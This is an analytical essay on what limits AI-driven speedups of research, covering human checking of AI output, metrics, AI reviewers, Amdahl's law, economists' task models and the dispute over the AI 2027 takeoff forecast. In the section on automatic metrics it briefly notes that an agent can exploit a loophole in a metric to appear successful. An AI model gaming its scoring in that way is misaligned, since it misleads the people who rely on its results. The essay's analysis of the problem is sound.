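Pertl's project ran into both limits. One was human checking, since she spent an hour correcting Co-Scientist. Weeks later she repeated the request but added the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. Faster checking would not have solved that problem, though a bigger budget might have.

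Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes another case, in which José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024, it returned five explanations within two days and ranked his unpublished answer first. Having that idea at the start might have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five was right.

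Automated laboratories could relieve the shortage of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that these laboratories can still run only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Computational fields can test ideas without a laboratory, but they can run short of computing power, which is the closest equivalent to laboratory capacity in AI research.

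### Automatic metrics

People can skip checking most results if a computer can score them. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, tried this in 2026 with an experiment called autoresearch. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the method as giving an AI agent a fixed dataset, a fixed metric and one file that it may edit. The agent runs experiments unattended and keeps only the changes that improve the score. Karpathy's file was about 630 lines of code for training a small language model.

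Znews' *Thử nghiệm gây chấn động giới AI* reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which raised training efficiency by 11% on a larger model. Karpathy had already spent months tuning the setup by hand. If a person needed ten minutes to assess each experiment, checking all 700 would take about 117 hours, while checking only the 20 successes would take just over three.

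Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated searches for better models that companies such as Google and Microsoft have run for years. He considers those methods far weaker because his agent can write its own code and learn from earlier experiments. Either way, people were already using metrics to avoid some of this checking before language models arrived.

Taking people out of the process suits work with a quick, objective score, such as making training faster or finding a better algorithm. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy thinks researchers should do this for such work, but expects less progress where quality is harder to measure. Removing people may also mean settling for a worse result. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 153 unattended runs by 18 AI models on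 a training-speed contest, and the best run closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record.

Checking results with a metric misses any error that doesn't lower the score. After hundreds of attempts on the same test data, some apparent improvements will be luck, and others won't carry over to real use. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents ran 75 experiments on Karpathy's task and kept seven improvements. Some of these worked by fitting more training steps into the 300 seconds allowed, which might do little for a model that trains for weeks. Trying the changes on a larger model, as Karpathy did, catches some of these errors. An agent can also exploit a loophole in the metric, which a person who looks only at the scores would mistake for a success.

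### AI reviewers

When no simple score can check a piece of work, another AI can review it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so an AI reviewer can add a good deal to a human panel.

Replacing the whole panel is riskier, because AI reviewers tend to notice the same things. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. A panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

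The AI conference AAAI tried AI reviews on its 2026 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Aletheia's results in mathematics are a stronger warning against relying on AI checkers. Its built-in checker sends faulty solutions back for revision, but most of the answers that experts could grade were still wrong.

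AI review works best as a first screen for large amounts of code or text, where many errors are routine. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects AI to go further and both write and review papers, because people can't read as fast as AI writes. That would bring $v$ close to zero, but nobody would be looking for mistakes shared by the AI author and the AI reviewer.

### Checking a sample

If people check a random tenth of the results, $v$ falls by nine-tenths. Sampling suits large batches of similar work where one error does little harm, such as labels on training data. It gives a good estimate of the error rate but leaves most errors in place. Suppose 10 results out of 1,000 are faulty and a person checks 100. On average the person finds one of the 10, and about a third of the time they find none. Sampling is therefore a poor way to protect against a rare error that could ruin a project.

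Reviewers can do better by checking the results most likely to be wrong or to cause damage, but they need an easy way to recognise them. Kostakos argues that academic reviewers can no longer treat a long, polished manuscript as a sign of months of careful work, because AI can now produce one on demand. For software, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may be accepted without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

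### Formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the whole check. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, however long the proof is. The same approach can work for software with a precise specification. Where it applies, this is the most reliable of the four methods, because no wrong step should get through.

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, even if the AI proved an unhelpful statement. A quarter of Aletheia's gradable answers were correct but not useful. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

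Parts of mathematics also haven't been formalized yet, and mathematicians may want to understand a proof even when they know it is correct. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. He thinks automated checking will have to combine formal languages with ordinary mathematical prose.

Experimental science has nothing like a proof checker. Its tools, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, are rigorous statistics, randomised experiments and preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. These tools make false conclusions less likely but can't rule them out, and preregistration is still rare in neuroscience.

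## How far abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions, but in practice groups can do somewhat more of one task to make up for less of another. A group with nobody free to pick the most promising of ten experiments can have AI run all ten. A researcher with one hour for a hard decision can start from a much more thorough AI analysis. Extra AI work is a poor replacement for the missing human work, but even partial replacement raises the maximum speedup. With a human-only share $h$ of 10%, abundant AI might multiply research input by 10, as in Amdahl's law, or by several hundred if AI work can partly replace human work.

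### The economists' task model

Economists study this with a model in which research consists of many tasks, and people or machines do each one. Total research input, $R$, is a kind of average over the tasks:

$$R = \left(\sum_i w_i\, r_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of working time that task $i$ took before AI, and $r_i$ is the amount of task $i$ the group does now divided by the amount it did then. If nothing has changed, every $r_i$ is 1 and so is $R$.

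The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, determines what kind of average $R$ is. At $\sigma = 0$, $R$ equals the smallest $r_i$, so doing more of any other task doesn't raise $R$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, $R$ is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the small values. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is two, as the economist Benjamin Jones points out in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Fed. So if AI did half the tasks without limit and people did the usual amount of the other half, research input would only double. At $\sigma = 1$ or more there is no ceiling, because enough of one task makes up for any shortage of another.

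When $\sigma$ is below 1, economists call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the model to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their version, machines take over more and more tasks in making goods and producing ideas, but don't get better at the tasks they already do. The tasks left to people can then hold back growth even when they are few. Growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both areas.

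The way slow tasks hold back the rest resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts to activities that hardly improve as others become cheap. In his talk, Benjamin Jones notes that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about $10^{17}$ in five decades, while average productivity in the economy has roughly tripled.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the model to a single research team with a fixed budget for people and machines. Unlike the 2017 model, his lets machines become far better than people at the tasks they do. If machines take a third of the budget and $\sigma$ is 0.5, infinitely productive machines would make the team's progress 2.25 times faster. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, the limit would rise to 4 times, and if it took over 90% of them, to 225 times. To speed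 up progress tenfold, AI would have to take over about half of people's tasks, however good it was at them, so taking over more tasks matters more than getting better at a few.

Jones's "machines" include telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, which better AI doesn't improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, perfecting it makes progress 1.44 times faster instead of 2.25 times.

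Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use weak links to explain growth in the whole US economy. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth since then. That estimate depends on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

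The paper also simulates the future with $\sigma$ at 0.3. If AI continues past patterns of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to an earlier draft, attributes most of the disagreement to this weak-links assumption.

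Jones and Tonetti also calculate that, at $\sigma = 0.5$, output would rise 1.5-fold if AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well and everyone else carried on as before. Benjamin Jones gets a 2.25-fold gain with the same share of work and the same $\sigma$, because the research team in his model spends the money it no longer needs for machines on hiring 1.5 times as many researchers. Moving freed resources to the remaining human tasks accounts for much of that gain.

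### A higher ceiling than Amdahl's

Tadepalli applies the task model to an AI company with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power for running AI. The company divides people and AI among the tasks optimally.

To find the ceiling, suppose that $h$ is 10% and AI labour is unlimited. People stop doing the 90% of the work that AI can do and concentrate on the other 10%, so each human-only task gets 10 times its usual amount of work, or $1/h$. AI's tasks get an unlimited amount. Since the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is negative when $\sigma$ is below 1, the terms for AI's tasks shrink to zero and only the human-only tasks remain in the sum:

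$$R = \left(h \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = \frac{1}{h} \times \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} = \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

In the middle expression, $1/h$ is the gain from people concentrating on fewer tasks. The factor after it is the gain from plentiful AI output, which partly replaces what people can't supply. At $\sigma = 0$ that factor is 1 and the ceiling is Amdahl's limit, 10 for this company. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the factor is 10, which raises the ceiling to 100. At $\sigma = 0.61$, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 370.

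The larger $h$ is, the less substitution helps. If only humans can do half the work, the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 4, compared with 2 in Amdahl's law.

Amdahl's law already includes the gain from people concentrating on the tasks only they can do. In the 100-day project, unlimited AI lets people spend all their time on the 20 days of human-only work, so they finish five projects in the time one used to take. Benjamin Jones describes Amdahl's law as a harmonic mean, which would suggest a $\sigma$ of 0.5, while in Tadepalli's model it corresponds to $\sigma = 0$. These descriptions are compatible because Amdahl's formula is a harmonic mean of the speeds of tasks, whereas $\sigma$ describes how amounts of work combine. A ceiling of $1/h$ can arise if people move between tasks that can't replace each other, or if they stay on their original tasks and $\sigma$ is 0.5. So Amdahl's law isn't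 evidence that $\sigma$ is 0.5 in research.

Moving people to the remaining tasks also helps only if they are good at them. In Tadepalli's model, an engineer who has spent ten years writing code is as good at choosing research directions as anyone else. If only a tenth of the staff could do the human-only tasks, and they were already doing them full time, the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.5$ would be 10 instead of 100, and at $\sigma = 0$ AI would bring no gain. Real companies are probably somewhere in between, since some engineers have good research judgement and others can learn it.

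Using one value of $\sigma$ for all tasks is another simplification. More AI analysis can partly replace a researcher's judgement about which experiment to run, but it can't replace a signature that company rules require. For tasks that people reserve for themselves, $\sigma$ is therefore zero and Amdahl's ceiling applies in full.

### How much AI labour it takes

No company has unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli measures AI labour in researcher-equivalents, so AI labour of 100 times human labour means that the AI does as much work on its tasks as 100 times the company's staff could. If $X$ is this multiple, research input compared with people working alone is:

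$$R = \left[(1-h)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\, X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + h^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

With $h$ at 10%, $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $X$ at 100, this gives $1/(0.0081 + 0.01)$, or about 55. The table shows other values for the same $h$.

| AI labour relative to human labour | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
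| 100 times | 10 | 26 | 55 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 27 | 93 | 207 |
| unlimited | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 |

With 10 times as much AI labour as human labour, $\sigma$ makes almost no difference, because research input comes close to its upper limit at any $\sigma$. That limit is the total labour supply, here 11 times the original staff. When there is less than 9 times as much AI labour as human labour, AI labour is so scarce that people still help with tasks AI can do, and research input equals human plus AI labour.

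A higher $\sigma$ raises the ceiling, but getting close to it then takes more AI labour. Reaching half the ceiling takes about 80 times as much AI labour as human labour at $\sigma = 0.5$, and about 700 times as much at $\sigma = 0.61$. A company with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour would get 68 times the research input at $\sigma = 0.61$, which is less than a fifth of the ceiling.

Companies may still be in the range where $\sigma$ hardly matters. In August, OpenAI's agents had 3.1 days of running time per human day. If they did as much per hour as its researchers, they would raise research input to at most 4.1 times what people produce alone, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

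### Why checking cancels most of the gain

These figures leave out the review load, $v$, which is the human time needed to check each unit of AI work. If AI labour is 100 times human labour, a review load of 1% would occupy every researcher full time and leave nobody for the human-only tasks, so the company would do better to use less AI.

Adding $v$ to Tadepalli's model shows how much better. If people divide their time in the best way between checking and their own tasks, and AI labour is otherwise unlimited, the ceiling becomes:

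$$\left(\frac{1}{h + (1-h)\,v^{\,1-\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

At $\sigma = 0$ this is Amdahl's ceiling with the review load included. At $v = 0$ it is Tadepalli's ceiling. For $h$ = 10%:

| Review load $v$ | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 28 | 35 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 11 | 12 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

If AI work needs no checking, raising the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work, $\sigma$, from 0 to 0.5 makes the ceiling on research speedup ten times higher. With a 10% review load, the same change raises the ceiling by less than a third. The gain is smaller because AI work makes up for scarce human work only in very large amounts, which take a lot of checking.

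In the formula, every unit of AI work needs the same amount of checking, which may be too pessimistic. When AI runs ten experiments because nobody had time to choose among them, a person might look only at the best result. Karpathy's metric automated most of this sorting, but a company without such a metric would gain little from a high $\sigma$ until it found ways to check results using less human time.

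### From research input to the pace of progress

A hundred times the research input doesn't make progress a hundred times faster. Tadepalli uses the standard equation from growth economics, in which the pace of progress depends on research input $R$ and the current level of AI technology $A$:

$$\text{pace} = \delta\, R^{\lambda}\, A^{1-\beta}$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and it is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a 100-fold increase in input makes progress 10 times faster. The 55-fold increase from the example above makes it 7.4 times faster, and a 370-fold increase makes it 19 times faster. A 10-fold increase, which is Amdahl's ceiling, would make it 3.2 times faster.

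The value 0.5 is only an illustration. Tadepalli can't estimate $\lambda$ separately from the other parameters in his model, and AI could plausibly lead to either more or less duplication. Copies of the same model may have similar ideas, just as AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms much more often than human reviewers do. But duplication arises when work is done at the same time. A company that uses AI to finish each experiment sooner can learn from the result before starting the next, so it should waste less work than a company that uses AI to run many more experiments at once, although the equation treats them the same.

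The gain in pace also tends to fade. The parameter $\beta$ is positive when ideas get harder to find, meaning each further percentage improvement in technology takes more research than the last. If research input jumps once and then stays constant, growth speeds up at first, then slows as the easier ideas run out. Benjamin Jones expects the same for progress that people measure in percentage growth, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Research input would have to keep growing to sustain the faster pace.

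### What the evidence says about σ

According to Tadepalli, nobody has estimated $\sigma$ for AI and human work on research tasks. He takes 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, which uses a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Two other growth models use 0.5 and 0.67. All three draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, so their agreement is weak evidence about research. *GATE* also lists as a limitation that its set of tasks is simple and fixed, whereas real tasks could interact in more complicated ways and new ones could appear.

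Jones and Tonetti use similar evidence to argue for a lower value. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for substitution between capital and labour, but treat them as upper limits for $\sigma$ between tasks. When wages rise, a business can use more machinery in tasks it has already automated, and it can also automate new tasks. The capital-labour estimates include both responses, while $\sigma$ covers only substitution among a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore choose 0.3. By their reasoning 0.61 is probably too high, and for $h$ = 10%, using 0.3 instead lowers the ceiling from about 370 to 27.

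They also offer evidence from computers. The share of income that US businesses paid for the use of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% by the 2020s, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing easily replaced other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. The fall suggests that $\sigma$ is below 1, but doesn't show how far below.

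For research itself, Benjamin Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The inputs to research were weak links in every field, and the median field had a $\sigma$ of about 0.5. This is the closest evidence on the question, but it estimates $\sigma$ from differences between people. A thousand copies of an AI model might make up for a scientist's weakness much better or much worse than a human colleague would.

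Jones also notes that statistical software does in seconds calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't started to progress ten times faster. Similarly, telescopes vastly extended human sight, and astronomers still can't explain dark matter. These historical examples are good evidence against a $\sigma$ of 1 or more, but they don't help much in distinguishing between smaller values. If a tool does 5% of the work in a field and becomes infinitely good at it, research input rises by 5% at $\sigma = 0$ and by 14% at $\sigma = 0.61$, a difference too small to detect in the history of a science. The difference becomes large only when AI does most of the work, which hasn't happened in any field yet.

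Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. They used figures on staff, wages and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying much more computing per employee, so the size of the response gives the elasticity.

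The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers depends on the measure of computing. With all research computing counted, it is 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. With the measure being how many experiments a company can afford at the scale of its largest models, it is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Computing became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages.

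Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, in every year. They took that ratio from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices another way, which would mean that a shortage of either computing or researchers limits research after all.

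Whitfill and Wu ask whether a shortage of computing for experiments would limit research once AI can fully replace human researchers. Their model of that future therefore has no human-only share, and even perfect data on their question wouldn't give the $\sigma$ in Tadepalli's formula. Their data also end in 2024, and they assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats scarce human labour and scarce computing for experiments as separate bottlenecks. A company could find that AI analysis replaces human judgement well but still have to wait weeks for its experiments to run, or it could have plenty of computing but nobody to decide which experiments to run. Tadepalli's model includes only the human bottleneck, so a shortage of experiments could keep research well below his ceiling.

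*GATE*'s range for $\sigma$, 0.17 to 0.83, therefore seems a fair summary of how little anyone knows about it. For $h$ = 10%, the lower end gives a ceiling of 16 and the upper end gives a ceiling of about 760,000. The uncertainty is much smaller for a company with a realistic amount of AI labour. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, the same range gives 16 to 82 times the research input. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, progress would then be 4 to 9 times faster, not counting any time for checking.

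An AI company could measure $\sigma$ more directly. Jones suggests varying how much of each task goes into a research benchmark and observing how the result changes, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. A company could, for instance, give some teams ten times as much AI labour as others while keeping their human hours the same. If the extra AI labour hardly improved the teams' results, $\sigma$ would be close to zero and Amdahl's ceiling would be about right. The company would have to choose teams that already had plenty of AI labour, because when AI labour is scarce, adding more raises research input whatever $\sigma$ is.

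## The dispute over AI 2027: can better choices offset slow tasks?

AI might also offset slow human work by making better decisions. If it picks experiments from which researchers learn three times as much, a laboratory makes faster progress even if no experiment finishes sooner. AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, made this argument prominent. In the scenario, AI speeds up its own development so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

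### The forecast and its multipliers

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the calculations behind the scenario. It defines four milestones and gives each a progress multiplier, which is how many times as fast AI software improves with AI's help as it would if people did all the research. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it.

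| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Median time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder but faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 years |
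| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

People working without AI would probably need more than a century to get from the top of the table to the bottom. With the multipliers, the median forecast is about one year, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the multipliers are right.

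To get the multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, that would speed up research fivefold only if everything except coding had taken no more than 19% of the original time. They don't claim this. They expect people to go on choosing experiments and interpreting results, and get their figure by estimating how much more a company with superhuman coders could learn from the same computing power:

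- giving the most urgent project all the computing it can use (1.5 to 3 times faster)
- running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times)
- wasting fewer runs on bugs (1.2 to 2 times)
- testing more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times)
- losing some progress because copies of one AI share blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

Multiplying these gives about 5.8, which they lower to 5.

The multiplier of 25 comes mostly from surveys. If every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same computers, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess from two small, informal polls that this shortage would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, which leaves a speedup of about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. They then deduct for lack of diversity, which gives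 26.

Beyond that point, AI 2027 relies on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Its forecasters asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being average. The median answer was about six times faster, with taste alone contributing a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent researcher is defined as being above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the average. That multiplies progress by $3.25^2$, or about 10, which raises the speedup from 25 to 250. The final increase, to 2,000, comes from a rough estimate of another factor of eight.

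In December 2025 the forecasters replaced this model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later. About two of those years come from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding. The old timeline had ignored diminishing returns to research, and a bug had inflated the speedups on the way to the first milestone. Another year comes from counting the computing power that experiments need. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

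### Newman's 200 activities

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected to AI 2027's multipliers, arguing that such extreme speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, AI researchers collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others.

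In the comments he gave an example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

This is Amdahl's ceiling with a human-only share $h$ of 1%. It allows the multipliers of 5 and 25 but not 250 or 2,000. For a multiplier of 2,000, the activities that AI can't speed up could take at most 0.05% of the original time, or just over a minute of a 40-hour week.

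### The reply from better choices

Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected this objection. They answered that progress also depends on how much researchers learn from each experiment. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, researchers could then run experiments at most twice as fast, but progress could still more than double if the AI chose much better experiments.

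For example, suppose a group spends 50 days choosing experiments and 50 days carrying them out. AI then makes the choices instantly but doesn't speed up the experiments themselves, so the same number of experiments takes 50 days and the overall speedup $S$ is 2. If the chosen experiments are also three times as valuable, those 50 days bring as much progress as 300 days used to, so the group makes progress six times as fast.

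Writing $g$ for the gain in value per experiment and $M$ for the progress multiplier:

$$M = g \times S$$

Amdahl's law limits $S$ but not $g$. The law still holds in this example, because the research process runs only twice as fast, but it doesn't apply to what the process achieves.

### When quality and speed multiply

The formula works if the amount of slow work depends on the number of experiments, but if it depends on the amount of progress, better choices create more slow work.

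Suppose a research group spends 45 days choosing experiments, 45 days running them and 10 days building the successful results into its next model. AI then makes the choices instantly, and three times as many experiments succeed. Running them still takes 45 days, but building in the results now takes 30. The group makes three times the progress in 75 days instead of 100, so it is four times as fast as before. Multiplying the speedup from instant choices (about 1.8) by the threefold increase in successes would give about 5.5, because that calculation leaves out the extra time spent building in results. However good the choices become, the progress the group used to make in 100 days still takes 10 days to build in, so the group can't become more than 10 times as fast.

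The full 5.5 would be right if the same number of experiments succeeded but each success were three times as large and no harder to incorporate. The effect of Newman's 10 activities therefore depends on whether better experiments reduce the human work needed for the same progress. If people have to test each new model for safety, larger improvements per model mean fewer tests, but if they have to collect new data for every new skill, better experiments don't reduce that work.

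The gains from faster testing and better choices also overlap when good ideas are scarce. Suppose a laboratory has 30 ideas in a year, three of which would work, and can test 10. Choosing at random, it finds one good idea on average. It would find all three if it chose perfectly or if it could test all 30. Either change triples the number found, but both together still find three that year rather than nine, unless the AI also thinks of better ideas.

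Some evidence suggests that multiplying separate gains overstates the total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their estimates for a superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, thought it too high, and used 25 instead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a similar future and asked about both the overall speedup and its parts. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation, the parts multiply to an average of 14, while the direct answers average about 5. This gap is a reason to be wary of large multiplied estimates, although the answers are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and the gap may come from careless guessing rather than from real overlap between the gains.

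In a later Second Thoughts essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman shows how several improvements could multiply to the 2,500 in the AI 2027 scenario. AI might choose experiments 10 times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and use 25 times less computing per experiment. But he calls any one of these a remarkable achievement.

Better choices may also come too late. Newman expects AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it becomes good at carrying them out. If so, its choices can't help much while people still do most of the thinking, which is when Amdahl's law matters most. Lifland expects a smaller gap. He argues that long coding projects also have intermediate steps that are vague and hard to grade, so an AI that can manage such projects will have learnt much of the judgement needed to choose experiments. Anthropic's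 comparison of next steps in research sessions gives his view some support, but only for small decisions.

The reply that better choices can offset slow tasks mostly doesn't apply to the multiplier of 5, because a superhuman coder automates coding while people still choose the experiments. Newman argues in a later essay that automating 80% of engineers' work wouldn't speed up AI research fivefold, because progress also depends on computing power and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument depends on better use of computing producing real gains and on people keeping up with the results. They acknowledge that the time people spend thinking and planning might become a limit sooner than they expect.

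How much taste can improve is also uncertain. One of Forethought's interviewees thought noise in experimental results limits how much it can improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of a limit among human researchers and guess that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best of them at choosing experiments. AI Futures Project now treats taste as the main driver of progress after full automation, but is less confident in its power. With its median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the multiplier would take 20% longer than the last, though the doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations.

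### When AI can do the slow tasks too

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered the example of 200 activities differently, arguing that AI only as good as people at the 10 slow activities can still do them faster. A superhuman AI researcher, as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, works 30 times faster than people. At that speed, the slow 1% of the work takes a thirtieth as long, which raises the cap on research speedup from 100 times to 3,000 times.

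The 3,000-fold speedup is an upper limit. The overall speedup would be about 760 if the other 99% of the work went 1,000 times faster, and 30 if AI did everything 30 times faster.

Still, Greenblatt is right that the original cap disappears once AI can do the 10 activities adequately. Those activities limited research to 100 times its old speed because people had to do them. When AI can do them, they are no longer part of $h$, and their speed depends on the AI.

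Newman replied that at some stage AI may be so bad at an activity that speed and numbers don't help. In his example, many fast AI researchers with poor judgement might still need people to choose their experiments. Greenblatt answered that such an AI would not yet be a superhuman AI researcher, because that milestone requires an AI to do the best human researcher's whole job. He thought an AI that reached it would probably have to match human experts at basically everything except vision.

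Newman accepted that his argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, not everyone whose work goes into a better model. In a follow-up post, he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone. He added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer, since the broader definition makes them harder to reach.

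That trade-off seems right, because if a milestone by definition leaves no slow human tasks, Amdahl's law can't reduce its multiplier, but all the difficulty of automating those tasks counts toward the time needed to reach it. People also have to reach it with only the smaller speedups of the earlier stages. Newman still doubted that AI would improve quickly at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and wanted someone to list everything that goes into building a new model. He also doubted that such large speedups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, real-world data and human experts.

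The milestones also describe only what AI *can* do. If a company reserves 1% of the work for people, or if people need 1% of the original time to check the AI's output, the speedup is again limited to 100x.

### Slow companies and fast ones

If people no longer have to do any of the work, the dispute is about how much research gains from faster thinking when experiments still need computing power. Defenders of high multipliers use a thought experiment to argue that it gains a lot.

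One thought experiment compares three AI companies. A normal company has a year to do research. A slow company has the same total computing power but only one week, a fifth as many staff, and nobody better than the normal company's median researcher. The slow company would surely achieve much less, and the thought experiment's proponent guesses that the normal company could match its total in a tenth of a year or less. An automated company has researchers who think 50 times faster than the normal company's, are 50 times as numerous and are all world-class. If the normal company is at least 10 times faster than the slow one, the automated company should be faster than the normal one by about as much. The proponent's best guess is a factor of 20.

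But Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt that symmetry, because slower thinking can delay a project much more than faster thinking speeds it up. Suppose a project takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments. It would take 2,550 days if people thought 50 times more slowly, about 25 times as long, but 51 days if they thought 50 times faster, which is less than twice as fast.

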